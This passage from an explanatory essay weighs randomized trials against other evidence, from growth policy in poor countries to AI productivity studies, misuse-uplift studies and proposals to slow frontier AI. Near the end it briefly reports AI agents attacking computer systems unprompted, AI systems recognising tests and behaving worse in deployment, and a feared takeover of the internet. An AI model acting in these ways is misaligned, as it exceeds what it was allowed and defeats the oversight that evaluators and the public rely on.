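This equals the gain from cutting poverty by one standard deviation in all ten countries without any extra growth (72.2 − 68.6). But the success rate of one in ten is an assumption, and at one in a hundred, the growth advice would produce a tenth of the gain.

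John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt made the same argument to donors in *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). ("Randomistas" is a common nickname for advocates of trials.) They argued that research and advocacy on growth would probably do more good per dollar than charities such as those GiveWell recommends, and thought that about four person-years of work would be enough to find better opportunities. Their conclusion depends on how often research and advocacy change a government's policy and how often the new policy raises growth, and no one has measured either well.

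### The replies

Defenders of trials usually answer that growth economics gives policymakers very little they can use. In 2009 Banerjee wrote, "Perhaps making growth happen is ultimately beyond our control." In *Poor Economics*, he and Duflo argued that economists know what they are doing only on small questions and should build up knowledge one trial at a time.

Pritchett answers by pointing to China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia, which changed their policies to grow, partly on economists' advice, and then grew much faster. He also cites Venezuela, which ignored warnings and saw its economy collapse. He values the extra output from India's accelerations in 1993 and 2002 at $3.6 trillion. These examples make it hard to believe that policy never matters, but they don't show how often economists' advice works, because he chose them knowing how they turned out. He acknowledges that similar advice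 seemed to fail in Latin America and parts of the former Soviet bloc.

Deaton, a Nobel laureate and prominent critic of the trials movement, takes a position between the two in *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (2019). He thinks comparing countries has taught economists more about what slows growth than about what speeds it up. He also calls the World Bank "half right" to turn from projects to whole economies, because better control of inflation and exchange rates eventually helped.

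A second reply is that small gains add up. Ogden (2020), in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, thinks this belief divides supporters of trials from critics more than any statistical point does. If progress comes from many small improvements, a trial need only suggest a good place to start on the next improvement. He cites estimates that bed nets have prevented 450 million cases of malaria and 4 million deaths, more than most researchers who study "big" questions can claim. But those estimates cover all bed nets, and many people would have received one without the Kenyan pricing trial. Ogden, who chairs GiveWell's board, admits that his story about the trial's influence is an anecdote.

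He also reports that Kremer used trials for practical reasons. Kremer told him he wanted more believable answers to real questions, and doubted that anyone thought trials were magical.

Trials have also grown large enough to measure some effects on whole markets. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues studied payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomized across 653 villages and varied how many villages in each area received money. The payments came to over 15% of the local economy. Households that received no money also gained, prices hardly rose, and each dollar paid out raised local output by an estimated $2.50.

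This partly answers the complaint that trials can't measure effects on people outside a programme. A small trial would have measured only the recipients' gains. But the villages shared a currency, a central bank and a trade policy, and researchers could not have randomized those by adding more villages.

Critics of trials have written much more in this debate than advocates have. Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020) collected many of the criticisms in *Randomized Control Trials in the Field of Development* and asked advocates to take part. All but one declined. Ogden suggests that the advocates saw little point, because the critics attack shared beliefs that few advocates hold. Most advocates also use other methods, and many agree with some of the criticisms.

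### What does randomization guarantee?

If trials were the only trustworthy way to learn about cause and effect, there would be little more to say about growth. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that trials have no such special status. (Cartwright is a philosopher of science.)

Randomization balances the groups only on average, so a single draw can be uneven, as with the lottery for the invented evening class. Deaton and Cartwright quote a claim from an official evaluation manual that readers can be confident that "our estimated impact constitutes the true impact of the program." That would be correct only if the groups happened to balance perfectly.

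Deaton gives the example of four villages, two of which will get a programme. If the villages decide for themselves, the two keenest will take it, and the comparison will be biased. A lottery would pick one of six possible pairs, so there is a one in six chance that it picks the same two villages and gives the researcher the comparison that randomization was supposed to prevent.

The example is correct but extreme. If ten of 20 villages are chosen at random for treatment, the chance of picking exactly the ten keenest is only 1 in 184,756. Milder imbalances are common, and the standard error is meant to account for them.

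Trials estimate average effects poorly when a few people have enormous outcomes. One participant in an American trial of health insurance had an extremely expensive pregnancy. If each group has 1,000 people and one person runs up a bill of $1 million, that person alone adds $1,000 to their group's average cost. The result depends largely on which group that person was assigned to, and the usual significance tests can mislead. Dropping the outlier from the analysis doesn't help an insurer, because the insurer still has to pay the bill.

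Ravallion, who used to run the World Bank's research department, adds that trials often cost more than non-randomized studies, so the same budget covers fewer people. In his invented example, a non-randomized study has a bias of 0.5 but includes twice as many people as a trial. Its estimate falls within 0.5 of the true value 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the trial. If the bias were large enough, the trial would be within 0.5 more often.

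A non-randomized study still isn't trustworthy by default. When Glewwe and colleagues compared schools that already had different numbers of flip charts, they got a precise but badly wrong answer. But the argument is a reason to consider evidence about exchange rates or inflation, even though nobody assigned them at random. Deaton points out that investigators find the cause of a plane crash without a control group.

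### How a favourite method picks the questions

Ravallion's main worry is that researchers who insist on trials will study whatever they can randomize. About two-thirds of some 2,200 published evaluations in poor countries used trials. The share was 93% in health but below a third in transport, energy, agriculture and economic policy. At the World Bank, the share of new impact evaluations using randomization rose from 19% before 2005 to over 80% in 2007–10.

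His example is deforestation. A household that cuts down its trees adds to global warming but doesn't pay for the damage, and the textbook remedy is a tax. Only a government can impose one, and few governments would choose at random whom to tax. Researchers in Uganda instead ran a trial in which a charity paid landowners to leave their trees standing. The payment makes households richer, while a tax would make them poorer, so the two will probably have different effects. After a successful trial, a government would have good evidence for the payment but none for the tax, which might be cheaper.

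Pritchett adds an example of money moving in the same direction. Britain's aid department originally funded the International Growth Centre to improve advice on growth, but the centre helped pay for the Moroccan microcredit trial.

It is harder to show that trials have reduced the total amount of work on large questions. Ravallion cites a count in which trials made up only about a tenth of the papers on development in 14 economics journals. He accepts that nobody knows what researchers would have learned if the money and talent had gone elsewhere. But he also mentions that Arvind Subramanian, once the Indian government's chief economic adviser, struggled to name a single trial that had helped him with the policy questions he faced, even though India has had more impact evaluations than any other country.

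### Easterly looks again

Easterly's earlier work on structural adjustment loans had found no effect on growth, and he was among the many economists who declared the reforms a failure. Easterly (2019), in *In Search of Reforms for Growth*, went back with 17 more years of data. This time he looked at economic conditions that policy strongly influences, instead of at loans. He counted five as extremely bad:

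- inflation above 40% a year;
- a black market premium above 40%, meaning that dollars cost at least 40% more on the street than at the official rate;
- a currency overvalued by more than 100%;
- bank deposits that lose more than 20% of their value to inflation in a year, after interest;
- trade that falls short of what is normal for a country's population by more than 40% of GDP.

Until the early 1990s, more than 35% of countries had at least one of these problems in a typical year. By 2015 hardly any did. The share of countries with inflation above 20% fell from about 40% in 1995 to about 5% in recent years. About half of African countries had a black market premium above 20% in the 1980s, and none did by the end of the period. Most of this improvement came after economists had begun to dismiss the reforms.

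Easterly then compared countries that had at least one extreme problem between 1980 and 1998 with countries that had none.

| | Annual growth per person, 1980–98 | Annual growth per person, 1999–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 countries with an extreme problem | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 52 countries without one | 2.3% | 1.7% |

Some of that recovery would probably have happened anyway, because countries with hyperinflation in the 1980s were often going through the worst period in their modern history and were therefore likely to improve.

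He also ran a regression that compares each country with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected the whole world. With all five problems included, growth was 2.7 percentage points lower in years when inflation exceeded 40%. It was 2.3 points lower when trade was extremely low, 1.6 lower with an extremely overvalued currency and 0.9 lower with an extreme black market premium. Negative interest rates made no clear difference. Controlling for civil wars and export prices changed the results little. Moderately bad policies, such as inflation between 20 and 40%, had a much less consistent link with growth.

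These numbers allow a rough prediction of how much growth should have risen. In Latin America, the share of years with inflation above 40% fell from 27.5% to 2.2%, which predicts:

(27.5% − 2.2%) × 2.7 ≈ 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year

Easterly did this for every problem and added up the results, then repeated the exercise with an old database that ended in the late 1990s. The table shows changes in annual growth per person, in percentage points.

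| | Actual rise | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| Africa, 1980–98 to 1999–2015 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Latin America, 1980–98 to 1999–2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Africa, 1980–88 to 1989–98, old data | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Latin America, 1980–88 to 1989–98, old data | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The old data therefore did support the pessimists. Countries had reformed less by 1998, and the data showed a weaker link between policy and growth. In one of the old regressions, very low trade was even associated with faster growth.

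### What the revision can and can't show

Easterly says repeatedly that he makes no claim about causes. Better policy may have raised growth, but growth may also have made better policy easier. For example, a government with a shrinking economy and falling tax revenue may print money to pay its bills, in which case low growth causes inflation. Something else may also have improved both policy and growth.

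The commodity boom of the 2000s is an obvious candidate, because it helped Africa and Latin America more than most regions. His check for export prices partly deals with this, but his price data end in 2007. Latin America's growth also rose by 2.5 points in the earlier period without any help from the policies he measured, which is a little worrying because whatever caused that recovery could have continued after 1998.

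Even if the link is causal, it supports only part of the Washington Consensus. Easterly had no good measures of privatisation or deregulation, and he left out budget deficits because a dangerous level for one country may be safe for another. His firmest results concern extremes that most critics of the Consensus would also have opposed. He also didn't measure the effect of structural adjustment loans, so his results don't vindicate them. Governments may have given up extreme policies because they followed the lenders' advice many years late, or because they had seen what hyperinflation did to their neighbours.

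### Building a comparison country

The synthetic control method estimates more directly what would have happened without a reform. Researchers weight several countries that didn't reform so that their average matches the reforming country as closely as possible before its reform, then use that average as the counterfactual. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country.

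In this invented example, a country reforms in 2000. The figures are income per person.

| | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| Country B | $1,600 | $1,800 | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| Country C | $2,600 | $2,800 | $3,200 | $4,500 |
| 60% B + 40% C | $2,000 | $2,200 | $2,300 | $3,000 |

The mixture matches the reformer exactly in all three early years, although neither B nor C resembles it alone. In 2010 the mixture has an income of $3,000, so the estimated effect of the reform is $300, or 10%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole $1,000 rise to the reform.

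Researchers test whether the $300 gap could be due to chance by pretending that each of the other countries reformed in 2000 and repeating the calculation. If there are 20 countries in all and the one that actually reformed has the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 20.

The method can still go wrong if something else happened to the reforming country at the same time. Governments often reform during a crisis and may receive new aid or debt relief when they do. A good match before the crisis doesn't show how fast the country would have recovered without the reform. Suitable comparison countries also become scarce when nearly every country is reforming, as Easterly's figures suggest was the case after the mid-1990s.

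He cites two studies that used this method and found benefits from market reforms. Andreas Billmeier and Tommaso Nannicini (2013), in *Assessing Economic Liberalization Episodes*, found that opening up the economy raised income in most regions, but that later cases, mainly in Africa in the 1990s, had no significant effect. Pasquale Marco Marrazzo and Alessio Terzi (2017), in *Wide-reaching structural reforms and growth*, examined 23 large reform packages and found that, on average, there was no clear gain for the first five years, but income was about 6% higher after ten.

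Kevin Grier and Robin Grier (2021) found a more favourable result in *The Washington Consensus Works*. They identified 49 large, lasting jumps in an index of economic freedom between 1970 and 2015, and compared the countries that made them with countries that hadn't reformed. Ten years later, the reformers were about 16% richer than the others.

That estimate may be too high because it covers only "lasting" reforms. If a reform goes badly, voters or a new government may reverse it, and the country then drops out of the sample. The 49 would therefore include too many successes. The index also rises when inflation falls, which can happen because an economy is already recovering.

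A gain of 6% would still matter a great deal. In Pritchett's table, growing 0.2 points faster for 20 years makes a country about 4% richer, yet it reduces poverty by more than an unusually pro-poor pattern of spending at the same median. If the gains from reform reached ordinary households, even the lower estimate of 6% would reduce poverty by more than that. But the 6% is an average over very different countries, and a finance minister can't tell from it which part of the reform package produced the gain.

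### Who scored the verdicts?

By 1995 Paul Krugman was calling growth in the reforming countries "distinctly disappointing," and the World Bank's chief economist for Latin America was saying much the same. High inflation was more widespread that year than in any other year in Easterly's data. Africa and Latin America were several years into their recovery when the economist Dani Rodrik wrote in 2006 that "nobody really believes in the Washington Consensus anymore."

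The critics were right that the promised growth hadn't come, but they were wrong to treat early results as final. Neither they nor the reformers had said beforehand how much reform would count as a fair test, or how many years it needed. The Washington Consensus never specified how low inflation had to be, or how much faster a country would grow if it complied, so both sides could interpret the results of the same decade as they liked.

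A better claim might have been that countries that bring inflation below 40% and keep it there for five years will grow at least one percentage point a year faster over the following decade than similar countries that don't. An economist could have written that down in 1990, and others could have checked it against the first reformers around 2005. Easterly thinks people rarely wait that long, because they want to judge a reform while it is news, and few economists are still interested once there are enough data to judge it.

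## Which AI questions can be tested by random assignment?

Economists have quickly taken up trials of AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Ohlenburg and colleagues, Center for Global Development, August 2026) counts entries in two public trial registries. Researchers registered just under 1,000 trials of all kinds in 2019, about 1,650 in 2024 and around 900 in the first half of 2026. Trials involving AI are on course to make up one in five registrations, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The count of AI trials is rough because it includes any entry whose description mentions a term such as "machine learning" or "chatbots", some of which may involve AI only slightly.

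The average AI trial is scheduled to last 11.3 months. In that time the leading companies release more than three generations of models, so a trial's results may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

Some trials are much faster. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI worked with Google DeepMind and the education ministry to test an AI tutor on more than 1,700 junior secondary maths students. Ohlenburg and colleagues report that scores rose by 0.26 SD after eight weeks, compared with 0.02 SD in a year for the Kenyan textbooks. But Google DeepMind makes AI and benefits from a good result, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts. The cost of the tutoring is also unclear.

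The ministry's support matters because Kenya's contract teachers raised scores when a charity employed them but not when the government did. In the larger of the two registries, 10.7% of AI trials involve a government, compared with 14.1% of all trials.

### Sixteen programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial to test whether AI helped 16 experienced programmers with their normal work. The researchers belong to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve, and had worked on them for an average of five years.

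Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. They completed 246 tasks and reported how long each one took. The researchers estimated:

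effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The researchers had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The table shows what each estimate implies for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 73 minutes |
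| Machine learning experts' forecast | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 143 minutes |

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times). But they wrongly expected AI to help, and they still believed it had helped after the trial was over.

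The trial is stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong than that AI slowed the programmers down. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown would have made all the forecasts badly wrong. By chance, the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. Before the researchers adjusted for this using the programmers' forecasts of difficulty, the estimated slowdown was 34%.

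Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very simple web server. Both results could be right because the tasks were so different.

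### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks these numbers are unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to join because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

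Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would shorten five of them by 10% and the other five by 60%, so it would save 35% of the time overall. If the programmer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Random assignment can't correct for the missing tasks, because they were never randomized. The comparison is still fair for the tasks that were randomized, but those tasks are no longer typical of the programmer's work. A less common problem made the comparison unfair. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they weren't allowed to use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

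METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud describe a pilot that randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight:

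8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times as fast

Comparing two models avoids the refusals and the held-back tasks, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The comparison also covers only one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

A survey is cheaper than a randomized experiment. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. At the median, respondents reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked about value. One reason for the difference is that AI makes minor jobs quicker, so people do more of them. A researcher may now spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days and wouldn't have been worth the time.

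Even the lower figures may be too high. In the 2025 trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR has also used 5,305 records of staff sessions with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the gains.

An accurate estimate for individual tasks still wouldn't show how much more a company produces. In a non-randomized study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. With AI agents, which can do longer tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. A trial in which only a few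 programmers use AI would probably miss this, because their extra code wouldn't overwhelm the reviewers.

### Trials that inform the release of models

An uplift study is a trial that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do. METR's developer trials are examples, even though the first found a negative effect. Companies and governments also use uplift studies to judge whether a model would help someone cause serious harm. Researchers typically give one group the model and another group ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the groups do on a task that stands in for part of a harmful project. If the model helps a lot, its developer may add safeguards or delay its release.

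For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized and seven looked at worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons.

With 110 people in two equal groups, the power formula gives the smallest effect that a study would probably detect:

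2.8 × √(2/55) = 0.53 SD

That is about twice the gain in Sierra Leone, so a typical uplift study could miss an effect that would count as large in education.

There are reasons besides sample size to be careful with a reassuring result. The people who worry governments most don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. Each study also tests only one or a few ways of doing harm, and a model that is no use for one may be useful for another. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that a complete novice might gain little from a model today but succeed with it after six months of practice with AI. A company about to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it over the next few years, but the study measures only what they can do now.

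These problems mostly weaken findings of no uplift. A finding of large uplift is a more reliable warning because the model has helped at least some people with at least one task, though that task may be unrealistic.

Outsiders often can't tell how much weight a result deserves because companies usually publish a short summary. One interviewee complained that these summaries may omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving the full details to a restricted group when publishing them would be dangerous.

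*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes 33 rules for such trials. Many are standard in economics, such as registering the plan in advance and analyzing people in the group they were originally assigned to. The rules specific to AI include recording the exact model version, measuring participants' existing skill with AI, monitoring who actually uses it, and disclosing any support from a company whose product is being tested.

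Their strictest rule concerns statistical significance. Most economists use a threshold of 5%, but for new claims about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues want 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true effect has to be about 3.65 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and even the larger figure requires:

2 × (3.65 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 167 people per group

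That is 334 in total, three times the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

A strict threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes workers more productive, because an early false result could mislead a young field. It makes less sense for a study of misuse, because a study of fixed size will miss more real dangers under a stricter standard, and missing one may be much worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to report the effect size and its confidence interval, and to treat evidence as a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether following their rules produces better research.

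### A treatment that keeps changing

An AI company can change its model partway through a study without telling anyone, whereas the textbook in the Kenyan trial stayed the same throughout. While planning an experiment, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, although its name hadn't changed.

If the model changes at the same point in the study for every participant who has it, the comparison with the control group is still fair. The trial then measures the effect of a product that changed during the study, and nobody can say which version produced the result. If some participants finish before the change and others start after it, they have received different treatments under the same name.

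To prevent the model from changing during a study, the company can keep one fixed version available until the study ends. This makes the test cleaner, but the results go out of date sooner, so researchers need a way to apply them to the next model. Ohlenburg and colleagues recommend planning for predictable improvements, such as falling costs, and admit that surprising ones are much harder to allow for. They also suggest adding a third group that uses a cheaper model or one that runs on most phones, since a government might be able to afford only that version.

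Repeating the same task with each new model, as METR did when it compared Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, could show a trend. It would also be expensive, because each round needs participants who haven't done the task before.

Some findings may still hold after the tested model has been replaced. The 19% slowdown is no guide to the effect of late-2026 tools, but the finding that skilled people can misjudge how much AI is helping them could well remain true, because it is partly about people. METR can check it again with each new trial.

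### A control group that uses AI anyway

Researchers can usually stop a control group from getting a new drug, but they can't easily stop it from opening a chatbot. If people in the control group use an equally good AI system, the trial will understate what AI does:

measured difference = effect of using AI × (share using AI in the treatment group − share using it in the control group)

Suppose AI raises scores by 0.3 SD and 90% of the treatment group use it. The table shows how the measured difference shrinks as more of the control group use it too, and how many people a trial then needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

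| Share of control group using AI | Measured difference (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 273 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 484 |
| 60% | 0.09 | 1,936 |

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several ways to reduce AI use in the control group. Researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI websites, monitor what the control group does, or keep the two groups apart. They can also let participants admit at the end that they used AI, without losing their pay. Rewarding good performance makes people work as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Cheating was rare in METR's first trial, where the researchers found three cases in 54 screen recordings.

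As AI spreads, a control group without it also becomes less realistic. Suppose economists build a farming adviser on top of an existing model and offer it to half the farmers in a district. If the other farmers start asking a free chatbot the same questions, the trial measures how much better the adviser is than the chatbot. That is a poor estimate of AI's effect on farmers, but it may be what a government needs to know before paying for the adviser.

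Companies could avoid some of these difficulties when they release new products in stages, as they often do. If they chose at random who got access first, researchers could compare early and late users in real conditions. Even without a lottery, the comparison would be fairly good if the order depended on something unrelated to the outcome, such as server capacity. The comparison would end once everyone had access, so it couldn't measure effects that take longer to appear.

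### Policies for an economy with AI

Researchers can also randomize policies meant to help people cope with AI. In July 2026 Anthropic committed $200 million to outside research on such policies. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities:

- how employers introduce AI and who gains from it;
- retraining and help with finding work;
- income support for people who lose their jobs to AI;
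- ways to give workers a share of the growth that AI produces;
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs.

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, which means about 7 to 40 projects. Grants of this size are enough for serious trials. Paying 500 people $1,500 a month for three years would cost $27 million before research costs. With a control group of another 500, the trial would probably detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations or more. The fund is also interested in a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand its help for job seekers, to test whether a programme that works on a small scale could cope with mass unemployment.

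Anthropic also wants to fund ambitious pilots, because on some questions "randomized control trials alone might only provide incremental evidence." That worry is reasonable. A trial that pays 500 people in a normal economy can show whether they work less, study more or feel healthier. If AI put a third of the workforce out of a job, wages, prices and attitudes to unemployment would change, and people might respond quite differently to the same payment. But a pilot without a comparison group has the same limitation, and it also can't show what the payments did. The Millennium Villages Project started without a good comparison group and had to look for comparison villages ten years late. Ambitious pilots will be much more useful if each has a good comparison group from the start.

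Anthropic also has an interest in the answers, because it sells technology that may put people out of work and would benefit from evidence that society can adjust. All five priorities assume that AI will spread and concern how to live with it. The agenda does include some uncomfortable subjects, such as taxes on computing power and on automation, and outside institutions will do the research. The bigger risk is probably in the choice of questions, as it was when development economists studied whatever their partner charities could hand out.

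### What this leaves for AI strategy

Trials can help assess the claims about testing, slowing down and funding safety research, but they apply to a different part of each one.

One test that an independent assessor might run before a model's release is an uplift study, a trial that can show whether the model helps particular people with a particular task. Such trials can improve pre-release testing, but they don't show whether a law that requires testing reduces harm. That also depends on what companies do with the results and whether developers elsewhere face the same rules.

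One argument for slowing frontier training is that AI may speed up AI research itself, leaving less time to make each new system safe. Trials like METR's can measure how much faster researchers complete a task, but the most relevant evidence about the pace of research is inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an expert review of such evidence, not a trial. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

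To test whether safety research also speeds up capabilities, a funder could give a new safety tool to randomly chosen research teams, then compare how quickly teams with and without it improve their models. Like a grant lottery, this would measure the direct effect on the teams that received the tool but miss most of the effect on the wider field.

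## Why can the largest AI strategy questions not be randomized?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, to improve their models more slowly. He thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Trials can test parts of the case for slowing frontier training, such as how much AI speeds up a researcher's work, but not the overall claim that slowing lowers total risk. Companies and governments now have to decide whether to act on that claim.

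He was persuaded without a trial. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks safety research needs many more years than America's lead over China allows. The two disagree about how long that research will take and how China would respond, and no experiment is likely to settle either point soon.

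### Companies that react to one another

Researchers have only one world to observe, and comparing companies within it, by slowing some and not others, is a good guide only if a company's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on what its rivals are doing. Researchers could assume something like this in the textbook trial, since a Kenyan school had little reason to teach differently just because another school had received books.

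AI companies have strong reasons to react. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by carrying on. The invented example below lists the expected damage from each of six companies, in arbitrary units.

| | Each slowed company | Each other company | Total |
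|---|---|---|---|
| None slow down | – | 10 | 60 |
| All six slow down | 6 | – | 36 |
| Three slow down, the others race ahead | 6 | 16 | 66 |
| Three slow down, the others partly follow | 6 | 7 | 39 |

A government wants to compare the first two rows:

effect of slowing everyone = 36 − 60 = −24, or −4 per company

A trial that slows three companies observes neither row. If the others race ahead, the trial will measure a gap of 10 per company, which makes slowing look two and a half times as effective as it is, even though the trial itself raised total damage from 60 to 66. If the others follow, it will measure a gap of only 1. Adding companies wouldn't correct either error, because both come from how the other companies respond, not from chance.

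Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Amodei thinks good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. But a rival would give up much more by slowing down than by adopting most practices that attract recruits. *America First*, a commentary on AI policy, suggests that slowing American companies would probably also slow openly released models from other countries, though it calls this speculation.

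Researchers could measure the wider effects of cash transfers in Kenya because they had hundreds of villages to randomize. An equivalent study of AI would need many separate AI industries.

### Waiting for a rare outcome

Suppose a company training at full speed has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and slowing down cuts this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need roughly:

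2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,313 years of company activity per group

With three companies in each group, that would take about 770 years and involve around 69 catastrophes.

Researchers would have to count smaller incidents instead, and these may be a poor guide to large ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen 39% of the time (0.9⁹). In addition, AI systems now more often recognise when someone is testing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave worse in use.

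Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. The average AI trial is scheduled to take about that long. If he is roughly right, even a fast trial might produce results only after the most useful time to slow down has passed. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI raised the same problem for AI policy in general, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

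Researchers can also stop most trials, or correct their mistakes, if one group does badly. The Kenyan schools that at first went without textbooks later received books or a grant. But if a company in the fast group lost control of its AI, or a hostile government overtook the slow group, ending the trial would not undo the damage. This doesn't settle which risk to take. A slowdown is probably easier to abandon than a catastrophe is to reverse, and Lifland would resume development if talks with China failed. But a country that had lost its lead couldn't recover it simply by resuming.

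### Nobody to draw the lots

A trial also needs someone who can choose which companies slow down and enforce that choice. The charity in Kenya could choose who got textbooks because it was paying for them. Amodei proposes three steps, of which Anthropic can take only the first on its own. That step is to let outside evaluators work inside the company much as employees do. The second requires companies in democracies to coordinate, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

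Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare that competition law may hinder even willing companies. Employees of AI companies who wrote to the US government in July said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

The US government has already held back particular models. According to Fortune, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials restricted GPT-5.6 because of what it could do, so a comparison with unrestricted models would suffer from selection bias. These measures also affected who could use finished models rather than how fast companies trained new ones.

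The Hugging Face breach did force OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Axios reported. That pause isn't a good test either, because the company stopped in response to something going wrong, just as a country may take an adjustment loan because it is in a crisis.

### What six companies could show

Even without these obstacles, a trial would be very small. In September 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). If a lottery slowed three of them for a year and researchers then counted the serious incidents at each company, they would be comparing only three companies with three others.

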